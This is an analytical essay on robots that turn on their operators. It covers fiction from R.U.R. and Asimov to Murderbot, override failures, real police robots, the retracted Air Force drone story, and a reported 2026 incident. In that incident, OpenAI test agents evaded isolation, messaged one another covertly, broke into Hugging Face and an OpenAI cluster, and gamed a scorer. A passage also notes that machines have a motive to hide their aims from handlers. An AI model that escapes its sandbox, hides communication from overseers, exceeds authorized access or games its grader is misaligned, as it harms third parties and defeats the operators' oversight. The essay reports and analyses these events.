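The narrator of Martha Wells's Murderbot books, which began with *All Systems Red* in 2017, is a SecUnit, a security guard made partly of cloned human tissue and partly of machinery. It is literally a slave. An insurance company owns it and rents it out to protect survey teams on other planets. Like every SecUnit, it contains a governor module that punishes disobedience with pain and can kill the unit if it keeps disobeying.

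Before the first book begins, the unit has hacked its module and can do as it likes. It considers becoming a mass murderer, then discovers it can reach the company's entertainment channels. It spends the next 35,000 hours or so watching serials while pretending to obey. "As a heartless killing machine," it says, "I was a terrible failure." It keeps doing its job, partly because the company would scrap it if anyone found out about the hack, and it keeps rescuing clients because it doesn't want them to die.

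Wells knowingly makes fun of this plot. The serials that the unit watches portray rogue SecUnits as monsters, and its clients have seen them too, so they are frightened when they learn about the hacked module. In *Artificial Condition* (2018), a robot built for sex suggests to the SecUnit that the two of them could kill all the humans. The SecUnit objects that nobody would be left to make the serials, and it suspects the other robot of imitating the way people imagine robots talk.

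The books take the mockery further through the unit's past. It calls itself Murderbot because it once killed fifty-seven people at a mine. The company erased the unit's memory of this, but its human tissue kept fragments, and it isn't sure whether it hacked the module in order to kill or because it had killed. It returns to the mine and finds records showing that a rival mining operation had planted malicious software, which drove the SecUnits to attack. The module was still intact during the massacre, and the unit hacked it afterwards so that nobody could make it do such a thing again. Anyone who had heard only that a SecUnit with a hacked module had killed fifty-seven people would wrongly assume that the hack came first.

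Something similar happens in *All Systems Red*, when hired killers plug a device into Murderbot that will force it to attack its own clients. Murderbot shoots itself before the device can take over. At the end of the book, Dr Mensah, the leader of the survey team, buys it to give it a home on her planet. It slips away on a cargo ship because it doesn't want anyone else, even someone kind, to decide what it wants. Radius asked for much the same thing before he asked for power over people, which Murderbot doesn't want.

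Wells has chosen an easy case, since her narrator has a conscience and is very funny. The narrator of John Sladek's novel *Tik-Tok* (1983) is also a robot servant who finds that the circuits meant to restrain him don't work, but he takes up murder for pleasure. Readers of both books can conclude only that removing a restraint doesn't determine what a machine will do next.

The television series, which began in 2025, adds a scene that tests how far the audience trusts the unit. When a woman takes one of its clients hostage, the unit shoots the hostage-taker in the head at close range. The clients, who had begun to treat it as a friend, are horrified. Though it was doing its job by protecting them, for a moment it looks to them like the rogue machine in the serials.

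### The Tachikomas

In the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex* (2002–2003), the police machines' disobedience does only good. The Tachikomas are blue, spider-like tanks with artificial intelligence and the voices of excitable children, and they work for Section 9, a security unit of the Japanese government. They pool their memories to stay identical, but they begin to differ anyway. An officer called Batou gives his favourite one natural oil as a treat, and another wanders off to help a girl look for her dog.

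Major Kusanagi, who leads the team in the field, listens to the Tachikomas debating whether they have individual minds and decides that weapons should not be so curious. They work out what she is thinking and try to behave more like machines, but she has them disarmed and removed from service. A few end up in civilian jobs. When a military force later hunts down Section 9, three of them leave their jobs to look for Batou and find him losing a fight with a soldier in powered armour. They have hardly any weapons left, so they attack with their bodies, and all three die, but Batou survives.

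Nobody had ordered the Tachikomas to come, and Kusanagi had removed them because she feared they would act without orders. They had to choose between protecting their team, as they were built to do, and following their most recent instructions, which were to work elsewhere. A sceptic could still call their choice obedience to an old purpose. In the second season, a new group of Tachikomas again acts without orders, steering the satellite that houses their minds into a nuclear missile to save a city of refugees.

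### Whether a revolt needs a mind

To revolt, a machine must at least have an aim that its handlers did not give it and recognise them as an obstacle to that aim. The watchbirds don't meet this test, because they attack an engineer to prevent murder, which is what he built them to do. A machine may not need feelings to revolt, since Archos could want humanity out of the way without resenting anybody. To have a grievance, though, it would have to be able to suffer or be disappointed.

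In *R.U.R.*, Čapek twice tests how robots respond to a proposal to dissect one of them. In the first act, Domin tells a robot called Marius to take Sulla to the dissecting room. Marius would do it and cannot say whether he would be sorry, and Sulla would let him. In the epilogue, Alquist proposes to dissect a young robot who shares the human Helena's name, and her companion Primus threatens to kill him. Unlike Marius, Primus has somebody he does not want to lose. Between these scenes, in the fuller translation, the robot Damon insists that Alquist dissect him for the good of all robots. He screams on the table, then staggers out and says that it is better to be alive.

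Damon's discovery is moving, but the playwright could give his robots whatever feelings he liked. The characters have less evidence of what a robot feels. In a 1972 essay quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Philip K. Dick imagined a man and a factory-made robot shooting each other and learning too late what the other was. The man shoots first and is surprised to see the robot weep and bleed. The dying robot shoots back and sees smoke rise from an electric pump where it had expected the man's heart.

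The robots' aims in *R.U.R.* are also less independent than their manifesto suggests. It includes an order that work must not stop, and a year later they have dug a billion tons of coal and set nine million spindles running for future generations that they can't produce. They still pursue their masters' purpose after removing them, which looks more like literal obedience than freedom. But people get their aims from parents, schools and books, and we don't usually say that a human rebel is merely carrying out his upbringing. It seems unfair to judge Radius differently because he got some of his aims from history books.

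### Whether the comparison is only about people

Čapek gave critics a reason to read the play as a story about people rather than machines. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of it in London in 1923, Čapek objected that they and others had paid too much attention to the robots. He was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. On this reading, Radius represents a human worker, and his revolt is comparable to the Russian Revolution of 1917. *Prove You're Not a Robot* (2024), a review of a new translation in the Los Angeles Review of Books, similarly remarks on the "irresistible desire" to use mechanical figures as metaphors, even for people.

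There is also a moral objection to the comparison. Enslaved people were people before anyone enslaved them, and slaveholders needed whips and laws because their victims wanted to be free, but a manufacturer can decide what a robot wants. If Walter really enjoys keeping house for Dredd, it is hard to say what anyone has taken from him, and calling him a slave may trivialize what enslaved people lost. The usual answer is that we can't learn whether the arrangement is fair by asking a servant designed to be content. That is true, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is unfair.

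Readers can still learn something about machines from the comparison if they look at conduct instead of feelings. Murderbot hides its hacked module to avoid being scrapped by the company, and the Tachikomas play dumb when they realise that Kusanagi is worried. A slave who had learned to read would have had the same reason to keep quiet. Any machine that had its own aim and knew its handlers would remove that aim would have a reason to hide it, whether or not the machine minded being a servant.

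The closest human parallel to an armed robot may be the slave soldier. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys from abroad, trained them as cavalry and relied on them for protection. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the sultan and took power. They had training, pay and a chance of promotion, which made them better off than most slaves, so ill-treatment alone does not explain the revolt. They also had weapons, and the robot gives Alquist much the same explanation when it tells him, "You gave us weapons."

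## Whether a more obedient police robot would be safer

People who fear police robots generally want more obedient ones, as a sultan who feared his Mamluks would have. That makes sense if the danger is a revolt, and some sense if it is a malfunction, as long as obeying includes stopping on command. It doesn't help when the instructions themselves cause the harm. The watchbirds keep a man from fishing to feed his family because they follow their instructions, and RoboCop freezes in front of Dick Jones, a murderer, because he follows his. More obedience would not have let the man fish, and it would have made Jones harder to catch.

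Builders and buyers of such a machine can therefore draw conflicting advice from the stories, and a buyer can't know which kind of trouble to expect.

Obedience is also different from having an override. ED-209 begins its demonstration on Jones's order, but his technicians can't end it.

### What went wrong with the overrides

| Work | Who commanded the machine | Override | Why it failed | Victims |
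|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golem of Chelm (recorded 1674) | The rabbi who made it | Erasing a letter on its forehead | It worked, but he had to stand under the golem to use it | The rabbi |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Owners and governments | Sending robots to the stamping mill | It dealt with one robot at a time, and Helena spared Radius | Nearly all of humanity |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Nobody, once Sledge had sealed the central brain | None, only an exemption for Sledge | The directive came before the exemption | Sledge and everyone the humanoids served |
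| "Watchbird" (1953) | The government, through seven manufacturers | Switching the birds off at weekly repairs | The birds classed this as murder and stayed away | The public, including prison staff and a surgeon's patient |
| *Westworld* (1973) | Control-room staff | Cutting the power | The androids had stored energy, and the doors had none | Guests and the staff themselves |
| *Chopping Mall* (1986) | The mall, through a central computer | Disabling the computer | The robots patrolled the way to it | Technicians, a janitor, teenagers |
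| *RoboCop* (1987), ED-209 | Dick Jones | A control panel | The technicians were too slow | Kinney |
| *RoboCop* (1987), RoboCop | The police and, secretly, OCP | The fourth directive | It worked, for a murderer | Anyone Jones chose to threaten |
| *Patlabor* (1989) | Operators, then a dead programmer's code | The operator's off switch | Some machines switched themselves back on | Police officers and the city around them |
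| *RoboCop 2* (1990) | OCP's psychologist | The drug Nuke | The sight of it made Cain lose control | People at a public presentation |
| Murderbot books (from 2017) | An insurance company | The governor module | It did not keep out a rival's software | Fifty-seven people at a mine |

Many of these overrides, such as the watchbirds' weekly repairs, depended on the cooperation of the machine they were meant to stop. People usually test such an override while the machine is behaving well, so it may pass every test and still fail when the machine misbehaves. In "Watchbird", the manufacturers build the Hawk as a substitute for an override, and by the end of the story the Hawk needs an override too.

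The overrides that worked, such as RoboCop's fourth directive, are a bigger problem for anyone who wants tighter control. Murderbot's governor module was also intact during the massacre at the mine, and a stronger one would presumably have made no difference, because the problem was who gave the orders. *R.U.R.* comes closest to a plain case for more obedience, but even there, people armed the robots because they could rely on them to shoot workers.

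### A robot that nobody could disable

In Bates's *Farewell to the Master* (1940), people try everything to control a robot, but nothing works or turns out to be necessary. A ship appears in Washington, and a godlike man called Klaatu steps out with an eight-foot robot, Gnut. A deranged man shoots Klaatu dead. Gnut stops moving, and the Smithsonian builds a new wing around him. Gnut is not a police robot in the story. The film adaptation introduced that idea.

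Scientists put enormous currents through the robot Gnut, soak him in acid and bombard him with rays. Visitors then hear in a recorded lecture that they "need have no fear of him now". Cliff Sutherland, a photographer, compares his pictures from two successive days and sees that one of Gnut's feet has moved. He hides in the museum overnight, where Gnut finds him, stands over him and walks away.

Later the authorities seal Gnut in a block of transparent plastic, but he melts it by heating his body. A tank shell knocks him down, and he gets up and breaks the gun while its crew scatters. He had been trying to rebuild Klaatu from a recording of Klaatu's voice. When Cliff asks him to tell his master that Earth is sorry, Gnut replies, "You misunderstand. I am the master."

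For three months, the public had been safe because Gnut did not want to hurt anyone, and the precautions had contributed nothing. The lecture had persuaded people that the precautions worked, which was arguably worse than having none. The killer in the story is a human. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists the story among those of the early 1940s that give robots a higher status than people, and Gnut behaves better than most of the humans around him.

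But this good behaviour is particular to Gnut, and nobody on Earth could have known about it beforehand. It also has limits. On his way to Klaatu's tomb, he carries Cliff on his shoulders past the artillery, which a police negotiator would call taking a hostage. Cliff supposes that his presence is why the guns do not fire.

### Klaatu's speech

*The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) turns Gnut into Gort, one of a race of robot policemen, and has Klaatu give the orders. A University of Michigan page on the film suggests that this reversal reveals a human fear of conquest. The reversal is only partial, because Klaatu says in the closing speech, which IMDb reproduces, that his people have given the robots "absolute power over us" in matters of aggression.

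Klaatu argues that planets are now close enough to threaten one another, so "there must be security for all or no one is secure". That security needs law, and police to enforce it. The police are robots that patrol in spaceships and act automatically against an aggressor at the first sign of violence. The penalty is so terrible that nobody risks it, so the planets can live without armies. Earth may run its own affairs, but if it takes its violence into space, the robots will burn it to a cinder.

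He doesn't explain why the power has to be irrevocable, but one possible reason is that a planet able to call the robots off could do so just before attacking its neighbour. The neighbour would know this and keep an army. The planets can safely disarm only if nobody holds a private override like the one Dick Jones has, which stops RoboCop from arresting him.

Klaatu compares the robots to the policemen whom people on Earth have always hired. The comparison fails on the point he needs it to support, because people can fire the policemen they hire, and his people have given up the right to fire the robots.

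A more practical difficulty is that somebody had to define aggression. When Klaatu first lands, a soldier mistakes his gift for a weapon and shoots him. Gort begins destroying the army's weapons, and, as Booker Horror's *The Day the Earth Stood Still (1951, Director Robert Wise)* recounts, Klaatu calls him off before he harms anyone. A frightened soldier's mistake is different from a planet's aggression. If the robots do act automatically, their safety depends on how well their makers defined that difference, and the makers of the watchbirds could not define murder well enough.

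Critics have objected mainly on political grounds, and Kozlovic (2013) collects several of their complaints in *Robert Wise's The Day the Earth Stood Still Part I*. John Brosnan wrote that placing basic human rights in the custody of a machine is an admission of defeat that "smacks of totalitarianism". Cynthia Hendershot called the result an "interplanetary police state". Kozlovic thinks Brosnan overstates his case, because the planets chose the system deliberately, its agents are benevolent, and it restricts only aggression.

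The robots' narrow scope is a good answer to the charge of totalitarianism, since a totalitarian state tries to control everything. The appeal to choice is weaker. Klaatu's generation may have chosen the robots, but their grandchildren cannot reverse that decision, and Earth has to decide under threat of annihilation. Phillip Gianos, another critic whom Kozlovic quotes, identifies the arrangement with Thomas Hobbes's, in which people submit to a ruler strong enough to keep the peace. But Hobbes's rulers were mortal, and he held that subjects owe obedience only while their ruler can protect them, whereas Gort's makers have given themselves no such way to end the robots' rule.

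Other writers imagined the same arrangement turning out worse. Sledge sealed the humanoids' brain against interference because he, too, wanted to end war. In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union tries to deter attack with an automatic bomb that nobody can disarm, but a mad American general attacks anyway. In "Two-Handed Engine" (1955), by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, robot Furies follow and execute murderers, and the public believes that nothing can call one off, but an official with access to the computers kills a man and calls off his own Fury.

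Klaatu offers only his word that the system works, and the plot doesn't entirely support his description of it. Before his death, he gives Helen Benson, a government secretary, a message for Gort. According to Washington State University's *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, Gort has vaporised two guards by the time she says "Klaatu barada nikto". He then stops. So a bystander with the right phrase can interrupt Gort, even though his makers cannot take away his authority. Klaatu boasts of doing without an override, but this one is better than any in the table.

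### What Asimov's First Law adds

Asimov keeps a human in command but limits the orders he can give. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a space base relaxes some of those limits. Its researchers sometimes work near radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but destroys robot brains. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them, which interrupts the work and, as Shmoop's *I, Robot "Little Lost Robot" Summary* notes, sometimes destroys the robots. The base therefore obtains robots whose First Law forbids harming people but does not require rescuing them.

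An irritated researcher tells one of these robots to go and lose itself, and it hides among sixty-two identical-looking robots that have the full law. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, wants to destroy all sixty-three. The missing robot is still forbidden to injure anybody, but she explains that it could drop a heavy weight over a man's head if it knew it could catch the weight in time. Letting go would not itself do harm, and once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it.

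The prohibition on killing had depended on the duty to rescue, and the engineers removed that duty without seeing that this would weaken the prohibition. Macintyre's proposal to add exceptions for the watchbirds carries a milder version of the same risk.

LitCharts' *Little Lost Robot* argues that the robot is only following its laws and orders, and that it is more ethical than the humans. That fits most of the story, since the researcher told the robot to hide. It doesn't fit the end, where Calvin exposes the robot and it tries to attack her to stay hidden. By then, the order the researcher gave in anger has become stronger than what remains of the First Law.

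A police force would probably ask for the same modification, because a robot with the full law would keep stepping in front of officers whenever they took a risk. The force would consider this a nuisance, as the researchers did, and the manufacturer would have a commercial reason to agree.

### A detective who cannot hurt anyone

*Galaxy* published "Watchbird" in February 1953. It began serialising Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* that October (Milicia, 2019, *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov*). In the novel, published as a book in 1954, a robot with an intact First Law investigates a murder. The robot, R. Daneel Olivaw, looks human, and his partner, Elijah Baley, is a New York detective who dislikes robots. The victim is a scientist from the Spacers, people whose ancestors settled other planets.

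Early in the case, customers in a shoe shop are close to rioting because robots are serving them. Daneel draws his blaster and threatens to shoot, and the crowd gives way. He later tells Baley that he would never have fired. According to TV Tropes, aiming at a crowd is one reason Baley suspects Daneel is a man. SuperSummary's *The Caves of Steel* reports that a robotics expert examines Daneel and finds that he complies with the First Law.

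The threat works only because the crowd takes Daneel for a human policeman. If they had known he was a robot, they could have ignored the blaster. A police department could hardly rely on this trick for long, because it would stop working once newspapers reported it.

The murderer is Julius Enderby, the police commissioner and Baley's superior. He has a robot office worker, R. Sammy, carry a blaster across open country that most city people are too frightened to cross. Enderby meets it at the other end, kills the scientist and hands the weapon back. According to a University of Michigan summary, R. Sammy broke no law, because it did not know the purpose of its errand and did not do the killing itself. Clarke's conclusion that nobody can make such a robot an accomplice to murder is too strong, because a commander can still use one by dividing the crime into innocent errands.

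Daneel's values are also narrower than his good manners suggest. His makers gave him a desire for justice, which he understands as the enforcement of every law, so the idea of an unjust law makes no sense to him. Baley has taught him a little about mercy by the end of the case, but until then he could have helped enforce a cruel law without using violence.

Even so, a robot like Daneel could do much of a police officer's routine work. It could patrol, interview witnesses, search a building, follow a suspect for a week without sleep, and stand between a gunman and his target. It could take a knife from somebody if it were strong and quick enough to do it painlessly. It could not fire a gun or swing a baton, and it might have to let go of a suspect who struggled hard enough to hurt himself.

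Criminals would learn to exploit a robot's duty to protect humans under Asimov's First Law. In his *Runaround* (1942), a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium because an order to fetch some exactly balances its instinct to protect itself. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by walking into danger, which forces the robot to rescue him. Anyone could use that method, including a burglar who holds a razor to his own throat and tells the robot to back away. A gunman with a hostage would be even harder for the robot to handle, since it might break the First Law by acting and would certainly break it by doing nothing.

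### The dilemma

A police force that wants its robots to deal with a gunman will have to let them hurt people, and must settle who decides when. A robot that obeys every order to shoot will shoot the wrong person whenever an officer gives the wrong order, while one that decides for itself will do so whenever its own judgement is bad. More obedience is safer only if the officer in charge is more trustworthy than the robot, because it replaces the robot's values and judgement with the officer's.

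A thousand human officers have a thousand consciences, and many of them would have to agree to carry out an order to fire on a crowd. Officers can also go on strike, as in *RoboCop*. A thousand obedient robots have, in effect, the conscience of whoever commands them. But a thousand robots that use their own judgement and run identical programs also have only one conscience, and if it contains a mistake, they will all make it. The watchbirds starved the country because they all made the same mistake about what was alive.

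Obedient police robots would also obey the next police chief, and anyone who stole the codes that control them, even if the city trusts only its present chief. A robot's own values may last longer than a chief's tenure, which is reassuring if they are good but disastrous otherwise. Gnut's values turned out to be good, but the people of Washington could learn this only by waiting to see whether he would kill them.

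### A robot that may refuse

A compromise between the two is a robot that may refuse an order to use force but may not use force without one. A shooting then requires both a human order and the robot's compliance. ED-209 could not have shot Kinney under this rule, because nobody ordered it to fire.

The drawback of letting robots refuse orders is that they will sometimes refuse proper ones. Suppose a force gives its robots a thousand orders to use force, and ten of them are wrong. If the robots refuse nine of those ten and also one in twenty of the proper orders, they prevent nine wrongs but also refuse about fifty proper orders. That may be worthwhile if an officer is standing by to take over, but if the robot is alone with a gunman, some of the fifty refusals will lead to deaths.

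Daneel comes close to this arrangement, but he must refuse every order to harm someone, whether the order is good or bad. R. Sammy shows that a robot can refuse only what it understands. Brillo does more than refuse orders, since it also releases people Polchik wants to hold. The golem in *Going Postal* will hurt people if a duly constituted authority orders it to, so in Enderby's city it would have taken such orders from Enderby.

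It would also be useful to let far more people stop a robot than start it, as the example of Gort suggests. A wrongful order to stop usually does less damage than a wrongful order to shoot. But a bank robber could learn a three-word stop command as easily as Helen does, and the robot would then let him escape.

Letting a police robot refuse orders also carries a risk. It could refuse because of a secret rule like RoboCop's fourth directive, and people could mistake the refusal for a moral objection. They would need to see the robot's rules before they could trust its refusals.

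A more obedient police robot would not necessarily help anyone. The android in *Almost Human* that left Kennex's partner to die would not have broken a rule that only forbids robots to use force without orders.

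## Whether real machines have turned on their operators in these ways

Most real police robots cannot disobey an officer, because an officer steers them. Police forces mainly use them to inspect suspected bombs and look into dangerous rooms. Officers also steered the robot in the best-known police killing by robot, so that case is not evidence for or against the four accounts in the fiction, which concern autonomous machines.

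### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot dead five police officers after a protest in Dallas. He held out in a community college while police negotiated with him by telephone for several hours. They then sent in a remote-controlled robot carrying a bomb, which killed him. According to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016), the department had bought the robot in 2008 for $151,000, and such machines usually inspect bombs. American police had apparently never killed a suspect this way before.

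The police chief, David Brown, said that his officers "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes". He said the only guidance he gave was to ask how much explosive they were using and tell them not to bring the building down. Two students were hiding in the building during the standoff. Brown also said that he made the decision to use the robot. The Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018) reported that a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

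Brown decided to use force, and his officers worked out how. The robot was no more responsible than a rifle would have been, so anyone who thinks the killing was wrong has to blame the police. The robot killed the man its handlers wanted to kill, so it was not a rogue machine.

Six years later, San Francisco tried to decide in advance who could give such an order. A new California law required police departments to list certain equipment, such as grenades and armoured vehicles, and get approval to use it. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that allowed robots to use potentially deadly force in extreme circumstances. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that trained officers operated the robots and that the department had no plans to fit the robots with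 guns. A robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building or disable an armed suspect. Only the chief and two other senior officers could authorise this, a stricter rule than any Brown had to follow in Dallas.

The board reversed itself a week later. Protesters had gathered outside City Hall with signs that read "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). The report gives the vote as unanimous, while San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) gives it as 8 to 3 for a ban. Most likely, the supervisors split over the ban and then all voted for the wider equipment policy that contained it. They also sent the question back to a committee, so the ban was provisional. Police in nearby Oakland had wanted robots with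 shotguns, but dropped the idea after public opposition and chose pepper spray.

The sign doesn't name the movie. In most of the movies it could mean, the machine picks its own target, whereas in San Francisco a senior officer would have had to approve the attack. But opponents also objected to police use of force, and that objection applies even if the robot obeys perfectly. Dean Preston, one of the supervisors who voted against the policy from the start, said the city should be reducing police use of force, "not giving them new tools to kill people".

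### A toddler and a security robot

The case involving an autonomous robot was much less serious. On the afternoon of the Dallas shootings, a security robot patrolling a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, collided with a sixteen-month-old boy, Harwin Cheng. The robot, a Knightscope K5, drives itself, is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds. It has cameras and sensors but no weapon.

*K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) gives two conflicting accounts of the collision. Harwin's mother said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving. It reportedly ran over his right foot. Knightscope said that the robot veered left to avoid him, that he ran backwards into it, and that it then stopped. He had a scrape on his leg and some swelling.

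Knightscope cited the robot's records, which showed no vibration alert and no sign that the motors had met an obstacle. Those records are consistent with the boy having only brushed against the robot, but also with the sensors having failed to detect him, which is roughly what his mother was alleging. The company apologised for a "freakish accident" and said its robots had covered more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident. The parents said a security guard had told them that the robot had hurt another child a few days earlier.

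If the mother is right, the robot malfunctioned or its designers had not prepared it for toddlers, whereas if Knightscope is right, the robot worked and a child ran into it. Either way, nobody decided to use force. The collision was an accident, as in *Chopping Mall*, but this robot was unarmed.

The New Daily's *The war between robots and humans is heating up*, a humorous article from 2017, says the robot "reportedly went rogue". It also describes incidents involving three other K5s. One ended up in a fountain in Washington, which some reports suggested was suicide. A drunken man knocked another over in a car park, and somebody in San Francisco covered a third with a tarpaulin and smeared it with barbecue sauce. These incidents suggest that the public poses a greater danger to security robots than the robots do to the public.

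### Police robots in 2026

Police forces have since acquired more robots, mostly for undramatic work. Athens has given its municipal police a robot dog. According to HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας*, the city introduced it with a video whose caption says that the dog doesn't eat or get tired and needs only a charged battery. The caption closely resembles Dick Jones's sales pitch for ED-209. The American immigration agency ICE plans to spend up to $2 million on remote-controlled robot dogs to inspect dangerous places before officers go in.

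The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028* reports that China has humanoid robots directing traffic at its borders and that a Thai police department has tried one for crowd control. In the same article, Ivan Sun, a University of Delaware professor who studies policing, predicts robots that use force or join high-speed chases: "It's coming." In *Humanoids in uniform*, a police lieutenant, Singh, argues that departments can't recruit enough officers, so humanoid robots could take minor reports and write traffic tickets. The robots already at work do far less than ED-209.

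In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) complains that the United States has no substantial regulation of when police may use force by drone. He writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes armed police robots. California's law is a partial exception, but it still lets a city approve such use.

Guariglia argues that the decision to arm police drones currently depends more on the manufacturers' ethics than on legislation. His example, reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, is Adam Bry, the head of the drone company Skydio. Bry said his company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and he called such bans "ultimately misguided". The interviewer had asked only about the military, and it is Guariglia who applies the answer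 to the police, but Skydio does sell to a great many police departments. In November Guariglia was still setting out what a ban should contain, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026).

### The drone that killed its operator

The reported incident that comes closest to the fiction never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator made the final decision and sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. He said the trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the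 operator, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it.

This account resembles the plot of "Watchbird". A machine has a goal, and it attacks a human who tries to stop it because being stopped counts against that goal. The engineers then forbid only the behaviour that went wrong, and the machine finds a way round the ban. The account is also timed like a story, with the tower as its punchline.

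The details are not very plausible. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* asks how a drone that needed human approval for a strike could have attacked without it, and why the trainers only deducted points for hitting friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks. In a simulation, somebody would also have had to make the operator and his tower possible targets.

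Hamilton soon told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a test, even in simulation. He added that nobody needed to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), could not find out who first came up with the thought experiment.

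By then the story had spread widely. It began in the society's summary of the conference, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* by Robinson and Bridgewater, which lists speculative fiction among the topics discussed. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* points out that the passage about the drone had the heading "Is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. People shared a screenshot of the passage on Twitter and Facebook. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* introduced the news with lines adapted from *The Terminator* about a machine that feels no pity and will not stop. Vice corrected its article, but the link still contains the words "goes rogue" and "kills human operator".

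Within about ten days, the explanation for the drone's behaviour changed from badly chosen points to a revolt. In Hamilton's version, the drone does what its points reward, which is close to literal obedience. By 2 June, an Instagram video was claiming that the drone "had a mind of its own", according to Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

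In July 2026, AI systems under test acted against their operators' wishes. To measure how well several of its models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are language models that work through long tasks on a computer. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. To pass, it had to break into a practice program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, but the test's designers did not know this.

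Agents that were stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, with help from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents got into its servers and obtained some private data.

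The agents also turned on their operator, at least in the sense of breaking into its computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters a week later. OpenAI describes all this as dangerous action "that no human directed", but humans had decided to run the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

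Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. METR's report finds that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and much less by stealing answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions online, but it also describes agents that already had the flag and kept attacking because of the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

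The August reports quote written reasoning in which agents note that the attack is outside their task and arguably unauthorised, then continue anyway. One agent held back until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical". This evidence casts doubt on Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A remark quoted in the same report, by Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" has held up better.

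Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, other staff dealt with an outage the agents had caused, but didn't understand what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, the tests resumed, and the agents soon set up a new message board. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company thinks the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

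This is much like the list of safeguards missing from ED-209's demonstration, but OpenAI responded better than Jones did. The company called the incident a "warning shot", published its findings and paused some of its training.

The evidence on motive has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied one week of activity. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say they note any missing information that is important to their conclusions. METR wants fuller independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and could take months.

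### Which of the four accounts fits

A malfunction explains some of the July incident, because many of the tasks were broken and the isolation failed, but it doesn't explain the agents' behaviour very well. If a fault were to blame, another machine of the same model should have behaved differently. OpenAI had in effect run that test hundreds of times, and most of the agents that found the message board joined the attack.

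Literal obedience comes closer, but the agents didn't stick to their instructions. A watchbird follows the wording of its orders and misses their purpose, while these agents ignored both to get a passing score. They had been told to break into a practice program, and some of them wrote that Hugging Face was not part of the task. They behaved like a student who breaks into the examiner's office to find out how the papers are marked. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. The company found that such cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it.

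The agents took orders from one another, not from a criminal or hidden owner. During its active periods, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. An investigator who traced the orders back would find another agent stuck on an impossible task of its own, rather than the person an investigator eventually finds in *RoboCop* or *Patlabor*.

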